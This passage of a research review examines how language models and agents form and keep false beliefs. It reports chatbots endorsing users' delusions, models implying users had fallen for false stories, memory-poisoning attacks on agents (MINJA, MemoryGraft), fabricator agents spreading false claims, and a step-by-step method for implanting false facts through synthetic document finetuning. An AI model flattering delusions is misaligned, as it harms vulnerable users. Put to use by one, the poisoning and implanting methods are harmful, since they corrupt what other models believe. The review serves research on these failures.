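The training was also short, at about 5,000 questions (20 steps of 256). The model that collapsed in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The comparison is rough because the models and problems were different, but Wilson and colleagues may have seen only the phase in which voting helps. They note that the errors in their experiment were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

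Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model, although nearly as accurate as fresh votes, moved the weights much less in the right direction. But Shafayat and colleagues, who measured test scores instead and trained for longer, found little difference between the two kinds of label.

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions. For example, a model that had learned a popular myth from its training text could give the myth's answer to every question on the subject, and these errors would reinforce each other. Their experiments with the length rule support this, but they did not test it on a real misconception.

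### An agent's own notes

An agent can reinforce a false belief without any change to its weights if it saves the belief and reads it again later. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes this in a model playing the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The agent kept a list of goals and a summary of its progress, and false statements about the state of the game sometimes got into both. Google called this "context poisoning". The agent could then become fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals, and the errors often took a very long time to undo.

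In one part of the game, guards let the player pass in exchange for a drink. A later remake requires tea, which does not exist in the original. Gemini had apparently learned about the remake in training, and it spent many hours trying to find tea or give it to a guard, despite repeated evidence that the game had none. For a second run, the developer told the model to play as if it had never seen the game before, and it avoided several errors of this kind.

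Other researchers have planted false entries in agents' memories. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. In MINJA, an attacker planted malicious entries just by sending the agent queries. In MemoryGraft, researchers planted false records of past successes, which the agent later retrieved and imitated, permanently changing its behaviour. The MemEvoBench benchmark also covers less deliberate causes, such as unreliable tools and biased feedback. These studies show what a false entry can do once it is in memory, but not how often agents write such entries unprompted.

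Outside evidence seems to correct a false belief best when it changes the agent's notes, as when other agents in the AI Village talked Gemini 2.5 Pro out of believing in an adversary. If an agent does not save a correction, or compaction leaves it out, the old belief can return.

### Groups of agents

In a group of agents, one agent's output can return to it through the others. This happened by accident in the AI Village, where agents convinced each other that a contact list o3 had invented was real. Yu and colleagues deliberately created these conditions to measure how far false claims spread and what stops them. They compare the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

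They wrote 540 false claims about things that do not exist, such as an extra member of a real pop group. Some claims were highly plausible, and others, including one about the largest prime number, were impossible. In each experiment, one of six agents, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five had to judge it for themselves.

The agents sent each other messages, kept private memories and could search a small simulated web. At first, this web contained only genuine background pages that did not mention the invented thing. The fabricator then added an article supporting the claim. For ten rounds, every agent searched the web, read its neighbours' messages, gave its view and updated its memory. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round.

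Very few models accepted the claims when the researchers asked about them, but many did after ten rounds with the other agents. The table gives averages across three arrangements of who could message whom. The choice of arrangement made little difference to the final result for most models.

| Model | Claims accepted when asked directly | Average acceptance after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
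| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

Accepting a plausible claim in these conditions is not obviously irrational. If every article about a pop group's new member said that she had joined, a person would probably believe it. Accepting impossible claims is more worrying, because no number of articles should persuade anyone that there is a largest prime. The four Qwen models still accepted impossible claims 82 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the most plausible ones.

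The agents' articles could easily look like independent confirmation. If all five agents accepted a claim from the start, they would publish 25 articles in five rounds, all tracing back to the same fabricator. But acceptance stayed high even when Yu and colleagues stopped the agents from publishing, so the fabricator's own articles were enough to convince them without this feedback.

Search was by far the most important channel. Agents running Qwen3-8B accepted the claims 85 per cent of the time when they could only search the web, 28 per cent when they could only exchange messages, and 7 per cent when they had only their memories. An agent with only its memories has little to save, because it has rarely seen anything that supports the claim, so the low figure does not show that false notes are harmless.

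Acceptance also depended on which model fabricated the articles. All the agents in the main experiment used the same model. When Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the fabricator for 100 of the claims, Claude Opus 5 accepted only 10 per cent of those claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 31 per cent. Stronger models may resist clumsy false articles better than they resist articles as good as their own.

To test whether the false beliefs would outlast their source, the researchers removed the fabricator at round five and let the other agents continue. Over the next five rounds, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. The test used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, the false articles stayed on the web and nothing contradicted them, so the agents had no new reason to revise their beliefs.

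Yu and colleagues then introduced contrary evidence, this time using only Qwen3-8B. Acceptance at the end was 84 per cent without contrary evidence, 57 per cent when they added articles refuting the claim to the simulated web, and 28 per cent when they sent a correction directly to every agent. With the direct correction, the share of claims that all five agents accepted fell from 82 to 11 per cent.

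Direct correction removed most of the false beliefs, but more than a quarter persisted. The refutation articles may have had less effect because they had to compete with all the earlier articles for the three results each search returned. General warnings hardly helped. Reminding agents from the start to think independently and judge the evidence reduced acceptance only to 80 per cent.

Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in China into paid services that posted many promotional articles online for a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it.

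### People and chatbots

A chatbot rereads the conversation, including its own replies, before each new reply. If it agrees with a user's false idea, that agreement becomes part of its later input and may also make the user more confident. The user's next message can then make the chatbot more likely to agree again.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this pattern in about 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of the logs came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Many of the delusions involved sentient chatbots or grand pseudoscientific theories. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed something impossible or highly implausible. By this measure, 15 per cent of the users' messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots'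 messages endorsed a delusion.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. They separately estimated how much the user influenced the chatbot, how much the chatbot influenced the user, and how much each influenced its own later messages. This model fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

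When a user endorsed a delusion, the chatbot immediately became much more likely to endorse one too, but this influence halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user started less than a quarter as strong but took almost twice as long to halve, so it was the larger influence after about two turns.

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall. It took about two and a half turns to halve, so the effects of successive delusional messages could build up. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's influence on the user and the user's influence on themselves each raised the corresponding odds by about 50 per cent, and the user's influence on the chatbot raised them by 27 per cent. This suggests that a chatbot may keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its earlier messages, as well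 as by flattering the user.

The study can't establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. It measures whether one kind of message tends to follow another, and a third factor could produce the same pattern. For example, a chatbot will keep endorsing the same theory if the conversation stays on that theory, whether or not its earlier replies had any effect. The participants were also an unusual group, chosen because something had gone badly wrong. An experiment would give clearer evidence, but drawing people into long delusional conversations would be unethical.

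Mehta and colleagues did not model a chatbot or anyone else correcting the user, so their results don't show whether these false beliefs would survive outside evidence. They cite earlier work suggesting that directly contradicting a person's delusions is often ineffective. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion, since most tests measure only whether it endorses one.

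### The lock-in hypothesis

The same process could happen to a whole population. Chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and later chatbots learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually leave people with false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

They support this with a mathematical model. In the model, a group of people want to estimate a quantity, and each keeps taking noisy but unbiased measurements forever. Everyone tells a chatbot their current estimate and how confident they are. The chatbot combines the estimates and reports the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. People treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its answer already contains their own earlier estimates.

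Suppose there are 100 people, the chatbot gives each person's report 20 per cent of its stated weight, and each person does the same with the chatbot's report. One person's measurement then counts as 0.2 of a measurement for the chatbot, and as 0.04 when it comes back to each of the 100 people. Added up across the group, it now counts as four measurements. After a second round trip it counts as 16, and after ten as about a million.

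Each new measurement counts only once at first, but the loop has already counted the earliest ones repeatedly, so they dominate the group's estimate however much evidence comes later. If those early measurements happened to be too high, the group becomes permanently certain of a value that is too high.

With *N* as the number of people, λ₁ as the weight the chatbot gives each person and λ₂ as the weight each person gives the chatbot, Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if

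*N* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, the product reaches 1 when the weight is 10 per cent in each direction (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). At 5 per cent, a measurement comes back at only a quarter of its original strength, so the echoes fade and new evidence outweighs them.

In this model, the false belief persists even with unlimited outside evidence. But the result depends on people never realising that the chatbot is repeating their own views, and on the weights staying the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each individual's opinion less weight in a larger group. They add that fact-checking, and abilities chatbots acquire from sources other than people, could move the group back towards the truth.

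They also ran a simulation with 100 agents and an authority that combined their views, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents discussed four contested opinions from an online forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On each topic, their views moved from a wide spread to near-agreement at one end of the scale. These were matters of opinion and no new evidence arrived, so the simulation shows that the agents converged, but not that they would keep a false belief despite evidence against it.

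Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. As they had predicted, variety began to decline faster after each of three switches to a newer version of the model. But overall, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant drop.

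Less varied messages may also be just as accurate, and people may have been using new versions for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the findings early evidence. They want future simulations to give agents new facts as well as the authority's opinion, because a false belief is locked in only if such facts don't correct it.

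## How firmly can a model's weights hold a false fact?

A model's weights can hold a false fact so firmly that the model defends it in a debate and relies on it in tasks that don't mention it. Researchers have deliberately produced such beliefs by training models on tens of thousands of invented documents. Confident errors from ordinary training seem weaker, because most disappear once the model reads relevant passages, although doubts about the current date are the best-documented exception.

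### Confident errors from ordinary training

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, studied wrong answers that models give with unusually high confidence, which they call delusions. They asked models factual questions and estimated confidence in several ways:

- the probability the model gave to the words of its answer
- how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly
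- the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true
- the confidence it stated when asked for a figure

A wrong answer counted as a delusion if the model's confidence in it was higher than the average confidence of its correct answers. This threshold was set separately for each model and each measure. The table gives results for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

| Model | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers above the threshold: word probability | Repeated answers | Judges own answer true | Stated confidence |
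|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 31.7% | 17.1% | 42.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |

The larger Qwen and Llama models made fewer mistakes than the smaller ones, but a larger share of their mistakes were delusions on the first three measures. That share fell with size only when measured by stated confidence. Measured by repeated answers, delusions made up 9.2 per cent of all the larger Llama model's answers, compared with 5.8 per cent for the smaller one.

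These shares are hard to interpret, because the threshold almost guarantees that some errors will exceed it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 95 per cent confidence and gets 95 right, then answers another 100 with 55 per cent confidence and gets 55 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But the average confidence of its correct answers is about 80 per cent, so the five mistakes it made at 95 per cent, a tenth of all its mistakes, count as delusions.

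The threshold is even more misleading when a model is about equally confident in everything. If a model states 95 per cent confidence in nine answers out of ten and 50 per cent in the rest, whether or not they are right, the average is 90.5 per cent and nine in ten of its mistakes count as delusions. Something like this may explain Mistral's 92 per cent. If so, the figure mostly means that Mistral's stated confidence is uninformative. When Xu and colleagues combined the other three measures, between 17 and 44 per cent of each model's mistakes still exceeded the threshold.

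They then tested whether delusions were harder to shift than other mistakes. When they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to decline questions it could not answer, it declined less often if its answer was a delusion. The same was true after they finetuned models to reply "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong. When asked to reconsider, the models stuck to their delusions more often than to their other mistakes.

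None of this shows that the models resist evidence. A request to reconsider is equally likely whether an answer is right or wrong, so the request alone should not change how likely the answer is to be right. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time can also be expected to repeat it when asked again.

Retrieval is a better test because it gives the model something to learn from. Xu and colleagues supplied 20 relevant passages with each trivia question. Delusions fell from 7.3 to 2.6 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, a drop of 65 per cent, while its other mistakes fell by 68 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, and Mistral's delusions fell by more than its other mistakes did. So most of these models' delusions were not persistent false beliefs in the sense used here, because the models answered correctly once they saw the evidence. Some of the remaining delusions may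 be persistent, but in other cases the passages may have lacked the answer.

Voting by other models removed even more delusions, up to 91 per cent for Mistral. But this method discards answers that the other models reject, so it does not change any model's beliefs. It also reduced the share of questions that Mistral answered correctly from 54 to 30 per cent.

### How researchers implant a false fact

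Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false. For example, a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, so a tester might want it to believe the situation is real. One way to do this is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following steps:

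1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It included background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then thought up particular documents of each type, wrote them in full, and criticised and revised them.
3. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model brings up the claim in unrelated conversations.
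4. They trained a finished assistant to predict this text, much as in its original training. The standard mixture was 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 web pages.

The documents are all based on the same detailed description, so besides repeating the claim, they supply auxiliary hypotheses that the model can later use to defend it.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four classes by how plausible the model would find them:

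- events after the model's training text ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false but conceivable events before then, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

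They compared the method with two others. One was a prompt asserting the claim, which they chose as the most convincing of 20 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly alters the weights associated with a particular fact.

### How deep the implanted beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, which covers how far a model uses a claim in related reasoning, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally like genuine knowledge.

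One of their false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see whether a model used this fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules of a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Both prompting and synthetic documents made models apply the implanted facts in tasks like these, except for some egregious facts. Models that learned a false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers were to find distant planets. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact but not the rest.

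Beliefs from prompting and beliefs from synthetic documents differed most when the model was challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The warning was true and directly relevant, but it only slightly weakened beliefs from synthetic documents. Beliefs from a prompt weakened much more.

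In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 debated the models for four turns, pointing out contradictions that the false fact caused. The models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept their beliefs, and often tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the invented world. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up.

Maintaining a claim after being shown a real contradiction is much better evidence of persistence than maintaining it after a request to reconsider, since a contradiction counts against the claim no matter who points it out. The models' persistence is partly reasonable, though, because they were trained on 40,000 documents supporting the claim and had no easy way to detect that all of them came from a single description.

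Longer reasoning did not help either. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, such as asking it to use up to 30 steps or to imagine spending a full working day on the question. None of these consistently reduced its belief in the false facts. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F was commonly recommended for cakes, then chose 450°F anyway. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

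The model in this experiment reasoned for no more than 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), because beyond that it only repeated itself. Models that can reason productively for hours might do better. However, Slocum and colleagues found that implanting false facts worked better in larger models and still worked when a model knew about the technique.

The egregious false facts were much more brittle. A model with the false law of gravity would use it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a passage that stated it. This model only partly believes the law under the working definition in the first section, because the belief predicts its answers to some prompts and not others. A model is trained on a vast amount of text about gravity, and the correct law is tied to many other things it has learned, so an implanted false law has far more to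 contradict it.

### What the models represent internally

A model could learn to act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. Slocum and colleagues checked for this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on general knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But it did the same for claims the model had only read in a prompt, and the model had abandoned those beliefs when challenged, so this result does not show that a belief is deeply held.

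They therefore built a stricter test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They then trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and checked whether it could judge the one left out. Without the implanted true facts, the probe might have learned only to spot anything that came from machine-written documents.

This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed every false event dated after the model's training text ended, and three of the five dated before. Those were the most plausible facts, and the probe could not distinguish the model's representations of them from those of genuine knowledge.

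A probe may be able to detect a false fact even when the model believes it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe partly relied on this difference.

### Can a prompt do the same?

Training a model on synthetic documents instills only the facts in those documents, so each new set of facts needs another training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this retraining by training one small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe any fact that appeared in a labelled slot in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts, trained the model on each document with the matching fact in the slot, and then tested it on facts left out of training.

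A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source, even in its chain of thought. On simple questions about the fact, the original model's responses met this standard 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

Part of this rise came from the model no longer saying where it had got the fact. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, training on 500 documents per fact raised the share of responses in which the model acted on the fact from 30 to 57 per cent. The share that met the full definition of belief, which also requires the model not to cite the prompt, rose from 8 to 32 per cent.

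When challenged, these beliefs also held up less well than those of models each trained on documents about a single fact. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then claimed to have checked authoritative references that stated the opposite. The new model held on to the false fact less often than those models did, but more often than the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised the measured belief further, in some tests to the level reached by single-fact training. But they warn that the model may have learned only to avoid mentioning the prompt, since they had trained it directly on their measure of belief.

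The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words that activity makes more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output. When the prompt contained a false fact, these words appeared often for the original model. They appeared rarely for the newly trained model, about as often as for a true fact. For a model trained on documents about one false fact, they appeared rarely for that fact but often for other false facts.

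This seems to conflict with the first probe in *Believe It or Not*, which classified prompted falsehoods as true even in a model without such training. The two experiments used different models and instruments, and one used a long, persuasive prompt while the other used a bare statement. Until somebody runs both instruments on the same model and prompts, neither is a dependable way to tell whether a model believes something.

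Implanting one false fact can also weaken a model's general ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including a mineral and a river the researchers had made up. Models trained on a single false fact lost much of this ability, while the model given its facts in the prompt kept most of it.

### When the weights disagree with the news

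A model's belief about the current date is roughly correct when training ends and becomes false as time passes, without anyone implanting a false fact. Documents with later dates then provide evidence against it.

The best-known case, Karpathy's experience with Gemini 3, is weaker evidence than its coverage suggests. News stories about it, including Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), retell the same posts, so they amount to one observation. According to BusinessGhana, Gemini 3 dismissed headlines that Karpathy supplied, then confirmed the same headlines once it could search.

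Other reports describe the same problem. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users complained that the previous generation of the model treated 2025 as the future and anything newer than its training text as a typing error. In another of jefftk's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, about a recent event at the White House, the model's reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated". The prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the reasoning treated this as a further sign that someone was testing the model.

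The model was clearly explaining away evidence, because the more plainly the prompt stated the date, the more the prompt looked to it like a test. Yet jefftk found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the false belief mostly slowed it down.

Such a false belief may matter more when the model acts. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another forum user describes using Gemini in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to convert a website. The model offered to add links supporting some of the site's claims about a war, but every link was dead. It then wrote that this was because it had thought 2026 was in the future. A model's account of its own mistakes may be wrong, but the same user got real links from Gemini's ordinary chat site.

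Some newer models still have this problem. Google DeepMind's researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, and it doubted the date more often than the models they trained on its answers. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test of three open models and found that Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 also disbelieved the date, though not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Gemini 4.

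Many apparent disputes about recent events have a simpler cause. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, ChatGPT told *Wired* that this had not happened. Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that it blamed the confusion on things like sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

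CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web. The model had probably not been retrained by then, so the most likely explanation is that it did not search the first time. Perplexity, a search chatbot, also denied the capture. The company said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so devoted less computing power to it. Both chatbots were out of date, and neither seems to have found evidence and rejected it. They made the error worse by suggesting that the user had fallen for a false story.

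In January 2026, Futurism asked ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 2027 was next year. Both first said no, then corrected themselves within the same answer (*Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, 2026).

### Why telling a model the date may not be enough

A model may have no single belief about the current year for a correction to replace. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly what year it was and also checked which verb they predicted after sentence openings such as "In 1960 there". A model that predicts "was" treats the year as past, and one that predicts "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The year at which the verb switches is the current year implied by the model's grammar.

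In 13 models without assistant training, the year implied by their grammar was within about ten months, on average, of the end of their training text. The year that models state comes from assistant training, a later stage. Before it, two OLMo 2 models gave different years across ten wordings of the prompt, with averages between 2011 and 2016. Afterwards, they answered 2023 every time. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that the example answers in assistant training largely determine whether Gemini doubts the date.

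The year a model states and the year its grammar implies also respond differently to correction. When the prompt gave a new year, the models stated that year 95 per cent of the time, but their grammar matched it less than 2 per cent of the time. A model whose training text ended in 2023 could therefore state that it is 2030 and still write about 2027 in the future tense. Further training on text with shifted dates moved the grammatical year to the target in only one of eight models. Direct edits to the weights could change either year, but not both together.

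The grammatical year may be only a habit of word choice, not a belief. It does not predict the date a model gives when asked. But it could help explain why Gemini 3 Pro accepted 2026 in its answers but treated it as hypothetical in its reasoning. That link is a guess, because van Adrichem and colleagues studied open models and did not examine Gemini's reasoning.

### Could a deep false belief form by accident?

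The implanting experiments show that a model's weights can hold a false belief that survives argument, reflection and an honest warning about its origin. They don't show how often such beliefs arise by accident. Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training mixture supported a single false claim and agreed with each other in detail. Ordinary errors rarely get that much support. A belief in the weights can drift only through more training, for example on the model's own answers, and not during a conversation or a long task.

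The consistency of wrong answers seems to matter as well as their quantity. Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about fictional entities, with some wrong answers mixed in. When the wrong answers to a question mostly agreed, delusions quickly became more common as the share of wrong answers grew. When they were scattered, the model made mistakes but was less likely to become confident in any one of them. A popular myth is more like the first case, because many people repeat the same wrong answer.

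Xu and colleagues found some delusions, or confident errors, even when the training set contained no wrong answers. For each delusion, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions whose answer matched the model's wrong answer, so the model had apparently carried that answer over. Removing the most similar questions cut the error rate from 6.8 to 3.8 per cent and the share of errors that were delusions from 9.9 to 3.8 per cent.

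These unplanned errors have not gone through the same tests as the implanted ones. Xu and colleagues did not have another model spend several turns arguing against the errors they studied, or check whether models used those errors in related tasks. A widespread myth might be held as deeply as an implanted fact, but these experiments don't show whether it is.

Developers can also instil a belief without stating it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions took the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable or that they were capable. At most 1.2 per cent of the replies contained words that named the belief.

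The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire in which each item had six possible answers, one for each belief in the study. The items covered topics absent from the training, such as how the models explained events and what they remembered. Before training, the models chose each belief about one time in six. After training, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

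The belief also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered correctly. In effect, they had acquired a false belief about their own abilities. Presenting the same sentences as another person's thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet, reduced the effect on the questionnaire by no more than half. A developer trying to give a chatbot a modest personality could accidentally produce a similar effect.

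## Do language models change their minds when the evidence changes?

Language models do change their minds, but often for reasons other than the evidence. In recent experiments, they have:

- chosen tests that could not prove their current guess wrong
- ignored results that counted against it
- given up a correct answer because a user objected

All three can leave a model with a false answer, but they need different remedies, and none is enough to show a persistent false belief. A guess that a model forms during a task is in its context, not its weights, so it should be easier to correct than the implanted facts that models defended in debates.

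### Tests that cannot prove a guess wrong

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them they followed a hidden rule. To find the rule, people proposed other sets of three numbers, and an experimenter told them whether each set followed it. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only six people were right on their first guess at the rule, although 21 found it eventually.

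Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12. The experimenter says yes, but the guess and the real rule both predict a yes, so the odds between them stay the same. The test can still feel like progress because it rules out some other possibilities, such as "numbers below seven". Testing 1, 2, 3 would have been far more useful, because the guess predicts a no and the experimenter would say yes.

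People whose first announcement was correct proposed, on average, 1.79 sets that broke their own guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among those whose first announcement was wrong. Psychologists consider this preference for tests that fit one's own guess a form of confirmation bias.

Testing only examples that fit a guess is not always a mistake, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers that go up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but not the rule, so testing it refutes the guess. Sequences that break the guess, such as 6, 4, 2, also break the rule, so testing them is useless. Testing only examples that fit is a handicap mainly when the real rule is broader than the guess.

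In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a version of this task with mostly broad rules. They tested three of the models both with and without a reasoning step, which made eleven set-ups. Each game began with three numbers that fitted several plausible rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "a mix of positive and negative numbers" and "at least one multiple of three". In each of up to 45 rounds, the model stated its guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they followed the rule. Each set-up played 80 games. The researchers turned each guess into a short program to check whether the next three numbers the model proposed fitted it.

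The table shows how often the models chose tests that fitted their own guesses and how often they found the rule. The last two columns give results with two prompts that psychologists had developed to help people with the task.

| Model | Tests that fitted the model's guess | Rule found | Rule found with "think in opposites" | Rule found with "two rules" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without a reasoning step* | | | | |
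| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| *With a reasoning step* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84% | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76% | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 74% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
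| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

In every set-up, the model mostly chose tests that fitted its guess, and the set-ups that did this less tended to find the rule more often. But confirmation bias was not the only obstacle. A model that finds a counterexample still has to think of a better guess. Adding a reasoning step to Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33 to 41 per cent, although it then challenged its guesses much less. Qwen3-14B without a reasoning step challenged its guesses more than any other set-up, but found the rule in fewer than a quarter of games.

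### How far the remedies helped

The "think in opposites" prompt told the model to pick one property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. For example, after testing 8, 10, 12, it might try odd numbers or numbers that go down.

The other prompt asked the model to find two rules at once, DAX and MED. DAX was the hidden rule, and MED covered everything that broke it. The feedback was "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a result that would have been only a "no" became an example of MED.

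Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent. These figures match the results for the six set-ups with a reasoning step. In the other five, average success rose from 19 to 25 per cent with "think in opposites" but fell to 13 per cent with "two rules".

The prompts seem to have worked partly by reducing confirmation bias. With the "think in opposites" prompt, the share of Qwen3-32B's tests that fitted its guess fell from 88 to 65 per cent, and it found the rule about 50 per cent more often. But QwQ-32B also improved by nine percentage points while choosing almost the same mix of tests as before. Some of that gain may be luck, since there were only 80 games. The prompts may also have helped in other ways, such as by making some models reason for longer.

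The researchers then tried to make the habit permanent by recording the tests that Qwen3 models chose under the "think in opposites" prompt and training models to choose similar tests without the prompt. Models trained on their own recorded tests did about as well as they had with the prompt. When the 8B model learned from the 32B model's tests, its success rate almost tripled.

The training also helped with a different puzzle, which psychologists designed for children. Some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine, and the player must work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs one of them or all of them. The trained models did better than untrained ones, but not as well as models given a version of the prompt written for this puzzle. That version raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57 to 86 per cent.

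Jhaveri and colleagues gave models hard maths problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and let them try up to five more times. The 8B model trained on a number game eventually solved 60 per cent of one set, up from 33 per cent without the training, and 40 per cent of another, up from 30. The 32B model's gains were small enough to be due to chance. So a habit learned from the game can help a small model abandon a failed solution, but it is less clear how much it helps a more capable one.

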